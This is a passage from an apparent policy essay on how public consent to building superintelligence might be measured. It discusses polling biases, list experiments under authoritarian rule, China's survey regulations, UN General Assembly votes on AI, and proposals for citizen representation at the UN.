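The extremes are implausible, because no country would answer unanimously. If organisers had good reason to think that support in the missing countries was between 40% and 80%, the range for the world in the first example would shrink to 58–68%, a clear majority. Evidence for those limits might come from neighbouring countries or from emigrants, although people who left may think differently from those who stayed. Organisers who publish the average of the polled countries as the world's opinion are assuming that the missing countries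 would have given the same average answer.

People who refuse to take part are a similar problem inside each country. If organisers treated the views of everyone who did not respond to the climate vote as unknown, its 6.8% response rate would mean that true support could be anywhere between 5% and 99%. Pollsters avoid such a wide range by assuming that people who don't respond hold much the same views as people of the same age, gender and schooling who do. This is often reasonable, because many people ignore calls from unknown numbers without knowing what they are about. The assumption is less reasonable when people hear the subject before hanging up.

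### Wording and low knowledge

Two polls in the same week of September 2026 gave different impressions of what Americans wanted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, while at least 45% of Americans in Politico's poll chose a pause. The answer options may explain the difference, because someone who wants slower progress has no suitable answer when the choices are pausing and continuing.

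Offering a conditional answer is even more important. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of American voters, mostly presented each policy alongside the strongest objection to it. Voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation. A poll that asked only whether superintelligence should be legal could count people with that view as supporters or opponents, depending on how they read the question. Pollsters could avoid this by adding a third answer for people who would accept superintelligence under certain conditions, then asking that group to choose the conditions.

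People also answer open questions very differently from direct ones. When Anthropic's interviewer asked users how AI might develop in ways contrary to their values, 6.7% raised existential risk. In Politico's six countries, between 55% and 65% of people said, when asked directly, that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The gap is so large that much of it probably comes from how the question was asked, although Claude users may well be less worried than other people. Many people may consider extinction a real possibility but not think of it unprompted, so an open consultation would understate their concern, and a direct question could overstate how much they had thought about it.

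The word "superintelligence" is also difficult to poll on, because a phone interviewer would have to define it in a sentence or two, in dozens of languages. If one translation suggested a very clever machine and another a machine that surpasses humanity, the countries would be answering different questions. A common check is to have a second translator put each version back into English without seeing the original. Organisers could also give random halves of each sample slightly different wording. If the two halves' results differed by ten points, a result of 55% would mean little.

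Many respondents would have no opinion on superintelligence. The climate questionnaire put "don't know" in brackets, which usually tells interviewers to accept the answer but not to offer it. This encourages people to choose something, which is reasonable when most of them have experienced extreme weather. With superintelligence, it could make guesses look like support. If 35% say yes, 25% say no and 40% don't know, excluding the last group would also raise reported support from 35% to 58%. A poll about consent should offer "don't know" openly and keep those answers in the total without counting them as yes.

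### Whether an answer can be permission

UNDP calls its survey a vote, yet fewer than one person in 100,000 took part, and no government had promised to follow the result. People answering a poll on superintelligence would also be giving opinions rather than consent, and they usually would not be told that anyone would treat their answers as permission.

Governments could give polls more force, as they could with a citizens' assembly, by agreeing to keep a ban until polls in every large country showed two-thirds support for lifting it. Respondents would then have some power to refuse. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, finds general support for regulation and international governance of AI but only low to middling trust in the governments and companies that would carry it out. People might therefore want such a rule and still distrust whoever administered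 it. Companies and governments would also have a strong reason to influence the answers, for example by advertising heavily just before the interviews.

Polls are better suited to disproving a claim of public support than to granting permission. A poll in which 80% of the world said yes would be good evidence of support, but it would not be permission. If only 40% said yes in a well-run poll, nobody could credibly claim that the public was strongly in favour, whatever governments or company chiefs had said on its behalf.

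## Asking people who live under authoritarian governments

About three-quarters of humanity live in autocracies, so the result of a world poll or assembly on superintelligence would depend heavily on their answers. Their governments may forbid the question. If a government allows it, people may give whichever answer seems safest. Even people who answer honestly may never have heard the case against their government's position, because the government controls the news.

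Lack of information is the problem organisers can do most about. Few people anywhere know much about superintelligence, and a briefing or a deliberative poll can explain the arguments as well in Cairo as in Chicago. It won't fully make up for censorship, since participants get one day of balanced material after years of official news, and they can't easily check it afterwards. But organisers can write the briefing themselves, while they have much less control over whether the government bans their survey or what people fear will happen to them.

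### China's rules on foreign surveys

Under the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004), a foreign organisation may not survey people in China directly and must hire an institution licensed for foreign-related surveys. The licence is enough for market research on a product or service. For a "social investigation", which covers almost any other kind of question, the institution also needs official approval for each project. A poll on whether anyone should build superintelligence would almost certainly count as a social investigation.

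The rules also apply to Chinese researchers who use foreign money or plan to send their results abroad, so a foreign pollster could not avoid them by asking a university in Shanghai to run the poll. A global citizens' assembly that surveyed its Chinese members might need approval too.

The institution has to submit its plan, its contract with the foreign client and the full questionnaire. If the survey covers more than one province, the National Bureau of Statistics has 20 working days to decide and can extend that by ten. Any later change needs new approval. A pollster who wanted to reword a question after a serious AI accident could therefore wait six weeks, by which time the same poll might have finished everywhere else.

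The grounds for refusing a poll are broad and include harm to national security, the national interest, social stability and the public interest. Officials gave similar reasons for the rules at a press conference in 2004, according to *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a note from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC). An official who saw advanced AI as a source of national power could use any of these grounds to reject a poll asking whether to give it up.

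The rules have since become stricter. The largest fine for an unlicensed non-profit survey was 1,000 yuan in 2004 and is 2 million yuan under the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Regulations for the Implementation of the Statistics Law*, in force since August 2017. Chongqing's statistics bureau was still applying the 2004 rules in June 2025, but promised decisions within seven working days. The officials who approve surveys are not independent of the government whose plans the public would be judging. The National People's Congress' *Statistics Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) places statistical work under the leadership of the Communist Party.

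Foreign organisations can still poll people in China. The UN's climate vote and the Ipsos survey on military AI both included people there. The 2004 rules also allow separate arrangements when the Chinese government works with an international organisation. A UN poll on superintelligence might get permission that way, but the Chinese government would then be a partner and could bargain over the wording of the questions.

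Official approval can also affect the answers. The questionnaire has to show the approving body and the approval number on its front page, and the interviewer has to tell people that taking part is voluntary. Some people may feel safer answering a question that the state has cleared, while others may take the number as a sign that the state is watching. The institution has to protect respondents' privacy, but officials can fine it for withholding relevant materials during an inspection, so it cannot promise that officials will never see the answers. The 2017 regulations bar officials from using identifiable data as the direct basis for penalizing respondents. It is less clear whether this protection covers people who answer a foreign survey, and it encourages honesty only if respondents know about it and believe in it.

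Pollsters also face risks. According to the journal American Affairs, investigators found a report by Yang Guansan, a Chinese survey researcher, on the desk of the deposed Party leader Zhao Ziyang after the 1989 protests. The authorities found Yang guilty of instigating the unrest and jailed him until 1991. He then ran his survey twice more.

Some other authoritarian states have laws that punish citizens for dealing with foreign organisations, according to *Researching Climate Obstruction in Authoritarian and non-Democratic Contexts*, a 2025 briefing by Martus, Poberezhskaya and colleagues based on researchers' experience in several regions. Under such a law, a person could get into trouble for taking part in a foreign-run consultation, whatever they said.

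### How a list experiment works

Preference falsification means stating a view you don't hold because your real view seems risky to express. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term and used it to explain why the communist governments of eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell. Pollsters can estimate how common it is with a list experiment.

Suppose researchers want to know how many people in a country really support its president. They randomly divide a sample into two groups. People in the control group see four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the other group see the same four statements plus "I support the president".

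If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the group shown the extra statement agrees with 2.7, then about 60% of people agree with the extra statement. People were assigned to the groups at random, so the harmless statements should account for about 2.1 in both, and the extra statement must account for the remaining 0.6. If 90% say they support the president when an interviewer asks them directly, the gap between the two estimates is 30 percentage points.

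Answering "three" does not reveal a person's view of the president, but someone who sees all five statements and answers "none" reveals that they do not support him. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing the harmless statements so that few people will reject them all, for example by including both "I like big cities" and "I prefer the countryside". They also avoid statements that somebody could check, such as whether a person attends a match every week.

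This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. The 95% margin of error for the difference between the two groups is

1.96 × √(*s*₁² / *n*₁ + *s*₂² / *n*₂),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers in each group and *n* is the number of people in it. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.9 statements in both, the margin is about 8 points. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points, and a list experiment would need roughly 26,000 people to match it. A national poll on superintelligence could therefore use a list experiment to detect a large gap, but not to tell whether support was 49% or 52%.

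### What people in China and Russia conceal

Researchers have used the method several times in China, with different results. Robinson and Tannenberg ran four list experiments on an online sample that was younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the population. Their list estimate of confidence in the national government was 66%, according to the anthropologist Hickel in *Support for government in China*. *Making the List*, by Nicholson and Huang, reports that Robinson and Tannenberg found a gap of 25 points between direct and list answers.

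Carter, Carter and Schick, whose 2024 study Hickel also covers, used a broader sample. A market research firm recruited about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November, using quotas to match the census by age, gender, income and province. Each person answered direct questions and then list versions of the same questions.

In Russia, Frye and colleagues measured support for Vladimir Putin in early 2015, using two national surveys of about 1,600 people each.

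| Study | View | Direct question | List experiment | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues, China | Supports Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
| Carter and colleagues, China | The government works for the people | 90–94% | About 65% | 25–29 |
| Carter and colleagues, China | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | Just over 50% | About 35 |
| Frye and colleagues, Russia | Supports Vladimir Putin | 87% | About 80% | 7 |

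The Chinese study also produced direct evidence of fear. In June, 64% of respondents said they would not join a protest against the government, and only 8% of those people, or about 5% of the whole sample, gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40% would stay at home out of fear.

Other estimates of overreporting are smaller. Blair, Coppock and Moor pooled 21 studies and found that people overreported support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. Nicholson and Huang found gaps of only 5 to 14 points in trust in China's central and local governments, and doubted that fear was the only cause. Hickel gives their corrected figures as 77% for the central government and 67% for local government. Even the lowest of these Chinese estimates is a majority, so people who live under an authoritarian government do not necessarily oppose it in secret.

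The list experiments may also exaggerate the gap. People tend to skim a longer list and undercount, which lowers the estimate even when the extra statement is harmless. When Frye and colleagues repeated their Russian work between late 2020 and mid-2022, Putin's support seemed to be 10 to 20 points lower than in ordinary polls. But their placebo lists, whose extra statement nobody had a reason to lie about, also produced estimates that were too low. This left considerable uncertainty about how popular Putin really was.

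Carter and colleagues call their estimates an upper limit on support, because people who worry about online surveillance may hide their views even in a list. Undercounting would make the estimates too low, so true support could be above or below them. The question order is another weakness, because respondents had just said openly whether they supported Xi, and some may have recognised the same statement in the list and guessed what the researchers were testing. The studies provide good evidence that many Chinese people hide political views, but the size of the gap is too uncertain to justify subtracting 28 points from every Chinese poll.

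### Whether AI is as sensitive as the ruler

All these gaps concern rulers and systems of government. No known list experiment has measured hidden views on AI in an authoritarian state, so the evidence is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that AI would be a safer subject. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg 2022), which uses answers from more than 228,000 people in 37 African countries, assumes that some questions are more sensitive in autocracies, which leaves many that are not. In a list experiment in Beijing, people hid their views mainly on fundamental political issues and were more open about the economy. Over half of the Iranians in the UN's climate vote said their country was handling climate change badly, which they would probably not have done if all criticism had seemed dangerous.

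The wording of a question can make a safe subject risky. Martus and colleagues report that authorities usually tolerate research on renewable energy or adapting to a warmer climate, but may not tolerate questions about fossil fuels or official corruption. Views on AI probably also vary in how risky they are to express. A Chinese respondent could say that they worry about losing their job to a machine without seeming disloyal. But a poll about consent has to ask whether their government may build superintelligence, and answering no is riskier because China's leaders have made AI a national priority and may want superintelligence.

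Pressures other than fear of punishment can also distort survey answers. China Leadership Monitor raises the concern that some Chinese citizens treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers, like the school exams they took on Party ideology. *Reputational Self-Censorship* (Chen, 2021) examines people on a Chinese question-and-answer website who hide political views because they fear the judgement of other citizens. If national success in AI is a source of pride, someone might keep quiet about their doubts for the same reason. Disapproval from other citizens also silences people in democracies, and it undermines consent less than a threat from the police does, but a poll that didn't account for it would still overstate support.

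A subject can also become sensitive quickly. After a political purge in Shanghai in 2006, people there professed more support for the authorities in a national survey, while less direct measures of their support fell. The effect was strongest among people who had other sources of information but were vulnerable to punishment by the state. AI engineers at state-backed companies would fit that description, and their honest opinions of superintelligence would be among the most useful. A government that punished a few prominent critics of its AI programme shortly before a poll could raise apparent support without persuading anyone.

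The size of the gap could decide the result of a world poll. Suppose 70% of people in autocracies and 60% in democracies say that they would permit superintelligence. Weighted by population, that is 67% of the world. If people in autocracies had overstated their support by 7 points, as in the 2015 Russian study, true support worldwide would be 62%. If they had overstated it by 28 points, as was typical in the study by Carter and colleagues, it would be 47%, short of a majority.

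Fear pushes answers only towards what people think the government wants. If most citizens tell a pollster that nobody should build superintelligence when their government is known to favour it, fear cannot explain that, and true opposition is probably higher. A "yes" under the same government is much weaker evidence of real support. The reverse is true where the government supports a ban. Organisers should therefore record each government's position before polling and be most sceptical of answers that agree with it.

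They could also measure the gap directly by randomly assigning people in each national sample to a direct question, a list experiment or a placebo list. A list experiment hides a person's view from the interviewer, but in China officials would still see the sensitive statement when they reviewed the questionnaire, and could strike it out.

### The deliberative poll in Zeguo

China has let ordinary people chosen by lot influence a public decision. On 9 April 2005 the township of Zeguo, in Zhejiang province, held a deliberative poll on its building plans, with advice from James Fishkin, the American political scientist who invented the method, and Baogang He, a specialist in Chinese politics. Local officials had listed 30 possible projects, including roads, parks and sewage works, which would have cost about 137 million yuan in total. The township had roughly 40 million to spend.

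The organisers chose 275 residents at random, and 235 completed the process. They filled in a questionnaire on the projects, discussed them in small groups led by local teachers, questioned experts in two larger sessions, and filled in the questionnaire again. By the end they knew more about the projects, and many had changed their minds. Sewage treatment gained support and finished among the top priorities. The township's legislature, the People's Congress, then adopted the 12 projects that the participants had ranked highest.

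This gave the participants more influence than people had in the 2021 global climate assembly or in Meta's deliberative polls on AI. But officials decided to hold the poll, fixed the budget and wrote the list of projects, so the participants could choose between a road and a sewage plant and could not question the officials' authority to tax and build. The local Party secretary, Jiang Zhaohua, later said that giving up some of his power had gained him more, because the process made the decisions more legitimate. Zeguo repeated the exercise in later years.

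The case is a useful test of an argument by the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues, who proposed a global citizens' assembly in 2011. According to the summary in *The Global Climate Assembly*, by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, they argued that China might see elections to a world parliament as a threat to its sovereignty, but that an assembly chosen by lot would put no pressure on single-party states to change how they hold elections at home. There is good reason to expect this, because elected politicians have supporters and a mandate and can become rivals to the ruling party. People chosen by lot have no campaign behind them and go home when the assembly ends.

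Zeguo supports part of the argument, since a one-party state let a random sample shape its spending without changing its elections. The 17 or 18 members from China in the 2021 assembly are further evidence that sortition can be acceptable. But Chinese villagers elect their village committees, so the Party tolerates some elections too. The village elections and the Zeguo poll both concern local matters and leave higher officials in control. That control may matter more to the Party than whether people are chosen by vote or lottery.

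A global assembly with the power to keep a ban on superintelligence in place would be much harder for the Chinese government to accept. The government could not choose the options put to the assembly, and it might have to obey a decision about a technology it considered vital. An assembly that claimed to speak for humanity, including 1.4 billion Chinese people, would also compete with the Party's claim to speak for them. Sortition removes the objection that Dryzek and colleagues had in mind, but a single-party state could still object to losing control of the decision. The argument is therefore much more convincing for an advisory assembly than for one that can keep a ban in place.

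### Protecting the people who take part

Organisers could hide participants' identities. Martus and colleagues recommend as much anonymity as possible, even for people who are happy to give their names, because a government may become more repressive after the interview, when participants can no longer take back what they said. They also suggest spoken rather than written consent and encrypted storage outside the country. In an assembly, members could use false names, keep their cameras off, and type their contributions.

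Anonymity prevents outsiders from checking who took part. A government could enrol its own officials, and in an assembly with 18 Chinese members, three who were secretly reading out instructions would make up a sixth of that group. An organisation could verify each person once and then destroy the record linking them to their name, but members would have to trust it with their safety. Anonymity would also make deliberation less valuable, since it is harder for other members to weigh a person's experience without knowing where they live or what they do.

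An online panel has no interviewer, which may make people more candid, and it can produce results within days. But it leaves out people without internet access, and it may not feel private. China Leadership Monitor points out that people who click on an online survey in China never know who the researchers are or whether the government can see their answers. The panel company may well know who its members are, because it usually has to pay them. A foreign organisation that recruited people in China without a licensed partner would be breaking the law, and participants would have to trust it to protect them from the consequences.

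Exiles can speak more freely than the people they left behind. Martus and colleagues describe researchers who turned to exile communities when work inside Russia became too difficult. Exiles are valuable advisers because they can spot questions that would frighten people at home or translations that sound like propaganda. But their views are a poor substitute for residents' views when measuring public opinion. Many left because they opposed the government, could afford to go, or had skills that other countries wanted, and some have relatives at home whom the authorities could threaten. If emigrants filled China's 18 seats in an assembly, it would look representative but include nobody who lives in China.

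Finally, organisers could publish results only by region, so that no government could see that its own citizens had defied it. The evaluators of the 2021 assembly similarly identified the members they interviewed only by region. This works well for quotations but less well for votes, especially China's, because China has about 85% of East Asia's population. If 60% of East Asians said yes, support in China would have to be between 53% and 71%, whatever people in the rest of the region thought. Anyone with separate polls from Japan and South Korea could narrow that range to a few points.

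Regional totals would hide the result in a small country such as Laos far better, but they would not protect a person whose interviewer or internet provider had passed on their answers. They would also prevent outsiders from checking the national figures, and make it impossible to require a majority of countries as well as a majority of people. A government would find it easier to claim that its citizens had consented if it knew that nobody could prove they had refused.

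## UN General Assembly votes as a form of consent

Only governments vote in the United Nations General Assembly, so a vote there on superintelligence would put no citizen at risk. Nearly every government has a seat, including those that would never let pollsters ask about superintelligence. The Assembly could vote within months, and it has been voting on AI since 2024. But most of its resolutions do not bind its members, and each country has one vote, whether it has 10,000 people, like Tuvalu, or 1.5 billion, like India.

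### What the Assembly can do

Under Chapter IV of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states or the Security Council. The main exception is a dispute that the Council is already handling. Some of the Assembly's decisions take effect at once, but these concern the UN itself, such as setting its budget, admitting members and creating new UN bodies. The Assembly has no such power over what a country allows inside its borders. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which works on preventing atrocities, notes that the Assembly also cannot enforce its recommendations.

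*General Assembly Reforms to Strengthen Its Effectiveness* suggests that the great powers of 1945 accepted one vote per country in the General Assembly partly because they wanted a UN that would not challenge their national prerogatives. They kept the power to bind other states for the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States each have a veto. The Council could in principle prohibit superintelligence everywhere, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it.

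Most Assembly resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. Article 18 of the Charter requires two-thirds for important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security, and the Assembly can add other categories by simple majority. A resolution on superintelligence might fall under either rule. Members that abstain do not count as voting, so if 60 of the 193 members abstained or stayed away, 89 votes would be a two-thirds majority. A member that is two years behind with its contributions can lose its vote.

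An Assembly recommendation can still have legal effects. The Assembly's 1963 declaration on outer space became the basis of a binding treaty four years later. The Assembly can also open treaty negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that Assembly resolutions can be evidence that states accept a rule as law, but it found that the resolutions condemning nuclear weapons fell short, partly because so many states had voted against them or abstained. A resolution against superintelligence would therefore need very wide support to change international law, and objections from the states able to build it would count heavily.

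### The Assembly's votes on AI

The Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for development. In it, the Assembly asks states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, which is perhaps the nearest it has come to recommending a ban on any civilian AI. China proposed the second, in July, on helping developing countries to build up their own AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that the United States supported it, and that both texts cover only civilian uses. The Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says they stress that international law applies there too.

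The Assembly adopted a third resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, after talks led by Spain and Costa Rica, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess existing research on AI in a yearly report, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI with scientists, companies and civil society. Both ideas came from a UN advisory body. That body also found that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in seven leading initiatives on AI governance, according to Mills (2026) in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. This exclusion is a strong reason to prefer the Assembly to a group of rich countries for questions that concern everyone.

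Negotiators had already limited what the Dialogue could produce. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* explains that under an earlier draft, governments would have negotiated a declaration on their common understandings. The final text only asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to hold consultations to agree on such understandings. In NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. On a yes-or-no question, that could be a sentence both sides can sign, such as a call for AI that serves humanity.

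The consensus lasted less than six months, until the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states cast no recorded vote. AP reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

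| Date | Text | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US resolution on trustworthy AI | No vote | | |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on building capacity | No vote | | |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | | |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft (in committee) | 79 | 57 | 42 |

The panel began its work despite the American objection because the Assembly could appoint it on its own authority. But if the Assembly voted 117 to 2 against superintelligence, the two opponents could include the country with the most advanced AI companies, and the Charter would not oblige that country to stop those companies from building it.

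The most divisive vote came in November 2026 in the Second Committee, where all members consider economic and development questions before the Assembly does. Russia drafted the resolution, which supported the panel and the Dialogue, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing nations and excludes military uses. The Russian news site 72news reports that Brazil, India and China voted for it. It passed by 79 votes to 57. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which follows a UN press release, gives 47, the same number it gives for a trade resolution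 at that meeting.

The Assembly was due to take up the draft in a plenary meeting in December. Mills, writing on 2 December, gives only the committee vote, and no plenary result is known. If the plenary vote matched the committee vote, the draft would pass under a simple majority but fail under a two-thirds rule, since the 79 votes in favour are 58% of the 136 cast for or against.

No known draft resolution has addressed whether anyone should build superintelligence. The AI texts so far concern access, human rights, development and expert advice. A government could have supported all of them whether it wants superintelligence built or forbidden.

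### The American and Chinese positions

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, took opposing positions when the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026. According to a short account by the Russian technology site CNews, the American representative firmly rejected global governance of AI and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China called for limits and close cooperation for safety. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said the opposing position would help certain major powers preserve their technological lead through monopoly. In his speech at the UN, President Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and meant to stay there.

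This is a secondhand summary, but the American position matches what Lovelace said in February. China's position is harder to interpret. Its government gives up little by calling for limits while the United States refuses to accept any, and it has mostly asked the UN to help developing countries. Mills reports that in October 2026 China released a plan that combines UN-centred regulation with more open-source cooperation. Sharing advanced models openly might narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, but it could also make a ban on superintelligence harder to enforce. China's support for UN rules is therefore not yet evidence that it would accept a General Assembly vote refusing consent.

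The American fear of authoritarian influence has some basis, because roughly half the world's states are autocracies. Neither autocracies nor democracies could reach a two-thirds majority alone, but either group could block one if its members voted together. If a ban stayed in place until two-thirds of states agreed to lift it, democracies could prevent autocracies from permitting superintelligence in the Assembly's name. A simple-majority rule would offer much less protection.

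### Two-thirds of states, 9% of people

Because each member of the General Assembly has one vote, a two-thirds majority can represent less than a tenth of humanity. Two-thirds of the 193 members is 129, and the 129 least populous members have about 720 million people between them, out of 8.2 billion worldwide, according to the UN's estimates for 2025 in the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects*.

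| Group of members | Votes | People | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7 most populous | 7 | 4.2 billion | 51% |
| The 129 least populous | 129 | 720 million | 9% |
| The 65 least populous | 65 | 77 million | Under 1% |

In theory, governments representing 9% of humanity could declare that the world permits superintelligence, over the objections of governments representing nearly everyone else. Governments representing under 1% could block a two-thirds majority. Real votes do not split by population size, because small states disagree with one another as large ones do. The danger is greatest in a close vote, when a few governments can decide the result and a rich country or company may be able to win them over cheaply.

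Organisers could correct for this by publishing the total population of the states on each side as well as the number of states. Five of the countries that voted for the Russian draft (India, China, Brazil, Russia and Mexico) account for 41% of humanity. The supporters therefore represented many more people than the number of countries suggests, and the draft might have won a majority by population as well. But this method counts 1.5 billion Indians as supporters of the draft, though hardly any of them can have heard of it.

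### A government's vote and its people's views

Weighting votes by population would help only if governments spoke for their people. Where people cannot remove their government, there is little reason to assume it does. A democratic government has a better claim to speak for its people, since voters gave it authority to conduct foreign policy, but its vote is still weak evidence of what those voters would agree to.

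Voters choose a government on many issues at once, so someone may vote for a party because of its tax policy but disagree with it about AI. If no party raised a subject in the campaign, the election result doesn't show what voters think about it. A party can also win with the support of a small share of registered voters. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 34% of the vote on a turnout of 60%, so about one registered voter in five chose the party that now instructs Britain's diplomats.

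American policy shows that a government's position can depend very little on public opinion about the issue. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, then called the UN's AI panel an overreach of the UN's mandate in February 2026. The election in between was decided mainly by the economy and immigration. Nothing suggests that Americans' views on AI reversed over that period, and most of those polled in 2025 wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built.

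Governments also vote for reasons that have little to do with the text. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections to the Russian draft were mainly procedural, EconoTimes reports. Mexico voted yes but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue. In February, Ukraine had abstained because it objected to the Russian expert on the panel. Similar motives would affect a vote on superintelligence, so the tally might not show what most governments thought about the question itself.

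Resolutions that pass without a vote are even less informative. Consensus in the UN means no government asked for a vote, and a government may stay silent because it considers the text harmless or because it does not want to stand alone. The United States let the Assembly create the panel by consensus in 2025, then voted against appointing its members six months later.

A democratic government could make its General Assembly vote better evidence of public consent by first putting the question to its parliament or a referendum. Ratifying a treaty often requires parliamentary approval, which is one reason to regard a ratified ban as firmer authorisation than a vote by diplomats. Parliamentary approval would add little evidence in a country where the ruling party controls parliament, and fear and censorship would affect a referendum there as they would a poll. But if a hundred governments each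 won a free vote at home, their joint position would come much closer to public consent than any Assembly resolution on AI so far.

### Driftnets and human cloning

States have followed some of the Assembly's recommendations and ignored others. In two resolutions, the Assembly asked states to give up a technology, with nearly opposite results.

In December 1991 the Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on fishing with large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992. The nets could be more than 40 kilometres long, and along with squid and tuna they caught dolphins, turtles and seabirds. The resolution was only a recommendation, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which had the largest fleets, ended this kind of fishing. Some boats carried on illegally, notably Italian ones in the Mediterranean.

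The resolution had passed without a vote, so no fishing nation could say it had been outvoted. The United States also backed it with the threat of trade sanctions. A 1992 law allowed it to close its ports to driftnet vessels and ban fish imports from countries that kept using the nets. Taiwan's compliance suggests that this threat mattered a great deal, because Taiwan sold to the American market but was not a UN member, had no vote in the Assembly and received no recommendation from it.

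The General Assembly was divided over its declaration on human cloning, which passed in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Britain voted against it and said at once that it would not change its policy. Two months later, researchers in Newcastle announced that they had cloned a human embryo under a British licence. China and South Korea also voted against the declaration and continued to allow such research.

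Governments were much closer to agreement at the start of the talks, when nearly all of them wanted to forbid cloning to produce a baby. They disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, which the United States, Costa Rica and many others also wanted to forbid. The supporters of a complete ban tied the two questions together and so lost the chance of a treaty against cloning to produce a baby. They won the vote with the support of 44% of the UN's members, but the countries they most wanted to restrain ignored the result.

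A resolution on superintelligence could fail in the same way if it also covered military AI, open-source models or access to chips. A narrow text that defined superintelligence and asked only whether to prohibit it would have a better chance of near-unanimous support. The vote would also be easier to interpret, since a government that voted no could not say that it objected to some other paragraph.

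Few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models, just as few countries had large driftnet fleets, while a cloning experiment needs only a laboratory. In 1991, however, the United States wanted the driftnet moratorium and had the economic power to punish countries that broke it. It now has the leading AI companies and rejects UN authority over them, so a ban on superintelligence would restrict the country best placed to enforce it before most others.

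### A parliamentary assembly and a citizens' initiative

One proposal would give citizens a place inside the UN through a UN Parliamentary Assembly. Democracy Without Borders now coordinates the campaign for it, which began in 2007. National parliaments would at first choose the assembly's members from their own ranks, and countries could later move to direct elections, as happened with the European Parliament in 1979. The General Assembly could create the body under its existing power to set up subsidiary organs, without amending the Charter, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.

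A parliamentary assembly would improve on the present system in two ways. The number of seats each country holds could depend on its population. Under a square-root rule, for example, a country with 100 times as many people as another would have ten times as many seats, so China would have about 60 times as many as Iceland instead of the same number. Members would also vote individually. If a country's delegation split 12 to 8 over superintelligence, the record would show a disagreement that a single government vote conceals.

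This benefit depends on the parliaments that send the members. In many electoral autocracies the opposition still has some seats, so its members could speak for people whom the government ignores. China's legislature has no opposition, and its whole delegation would presumably vote as the Communist Party wished. Weighting seats by population would then give the party more influence than it has through China's one vote today. Electing members directly would solve this problem only in countries with free elections.

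As an advisory body, a parliamentary assembly could question the heads of AI companies in public and recommend how governments should vote. Its approval would count as authorisation by representatives, and at least those from democracies would have a better mandate than diplomats. But campaigners have sought such an assembly for nearly two decades and the General Assembly has not created it, while companies hope to build superintelligence in less time than that.

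The other proposal, a UN World Citizens' Initiative, would let people put a subject on the UN's agenda by petition. Democracy Without Borders, Democracy International and the civil-society alliance CIVICUS launched a campaign for it in 2019. In one version, an initiative would need five million signatures and a minimum level of support in every region. The UN would then have to consider the initiative but could reject it.

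Five million people are about 0.06% of humanity, so their signatures could not show public consent, and neither can those on the Statement on Superintelligence. But an initiative could bring the question before the General Assembly without waiting for a government to propose a resolution on superintelligence, which none is known to have done. Signing would carry some risk for people in authoritarian states, because the UN would need names to check that the signatures were real.

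Companies could use the low threshold too. A company whose chatbot has a billion users could invite them all to sign an initiative in favour of superintelligence, and would need only one in 200 to do so. The organisers would need rules against such recruitment, or at least a requirement to disclose who paid for it. The EU already has a similar instrument that requires a million signatures from at least seven countries. The European Commission must give a reasoned answer to each successful initiative, but may decide to do nothing.

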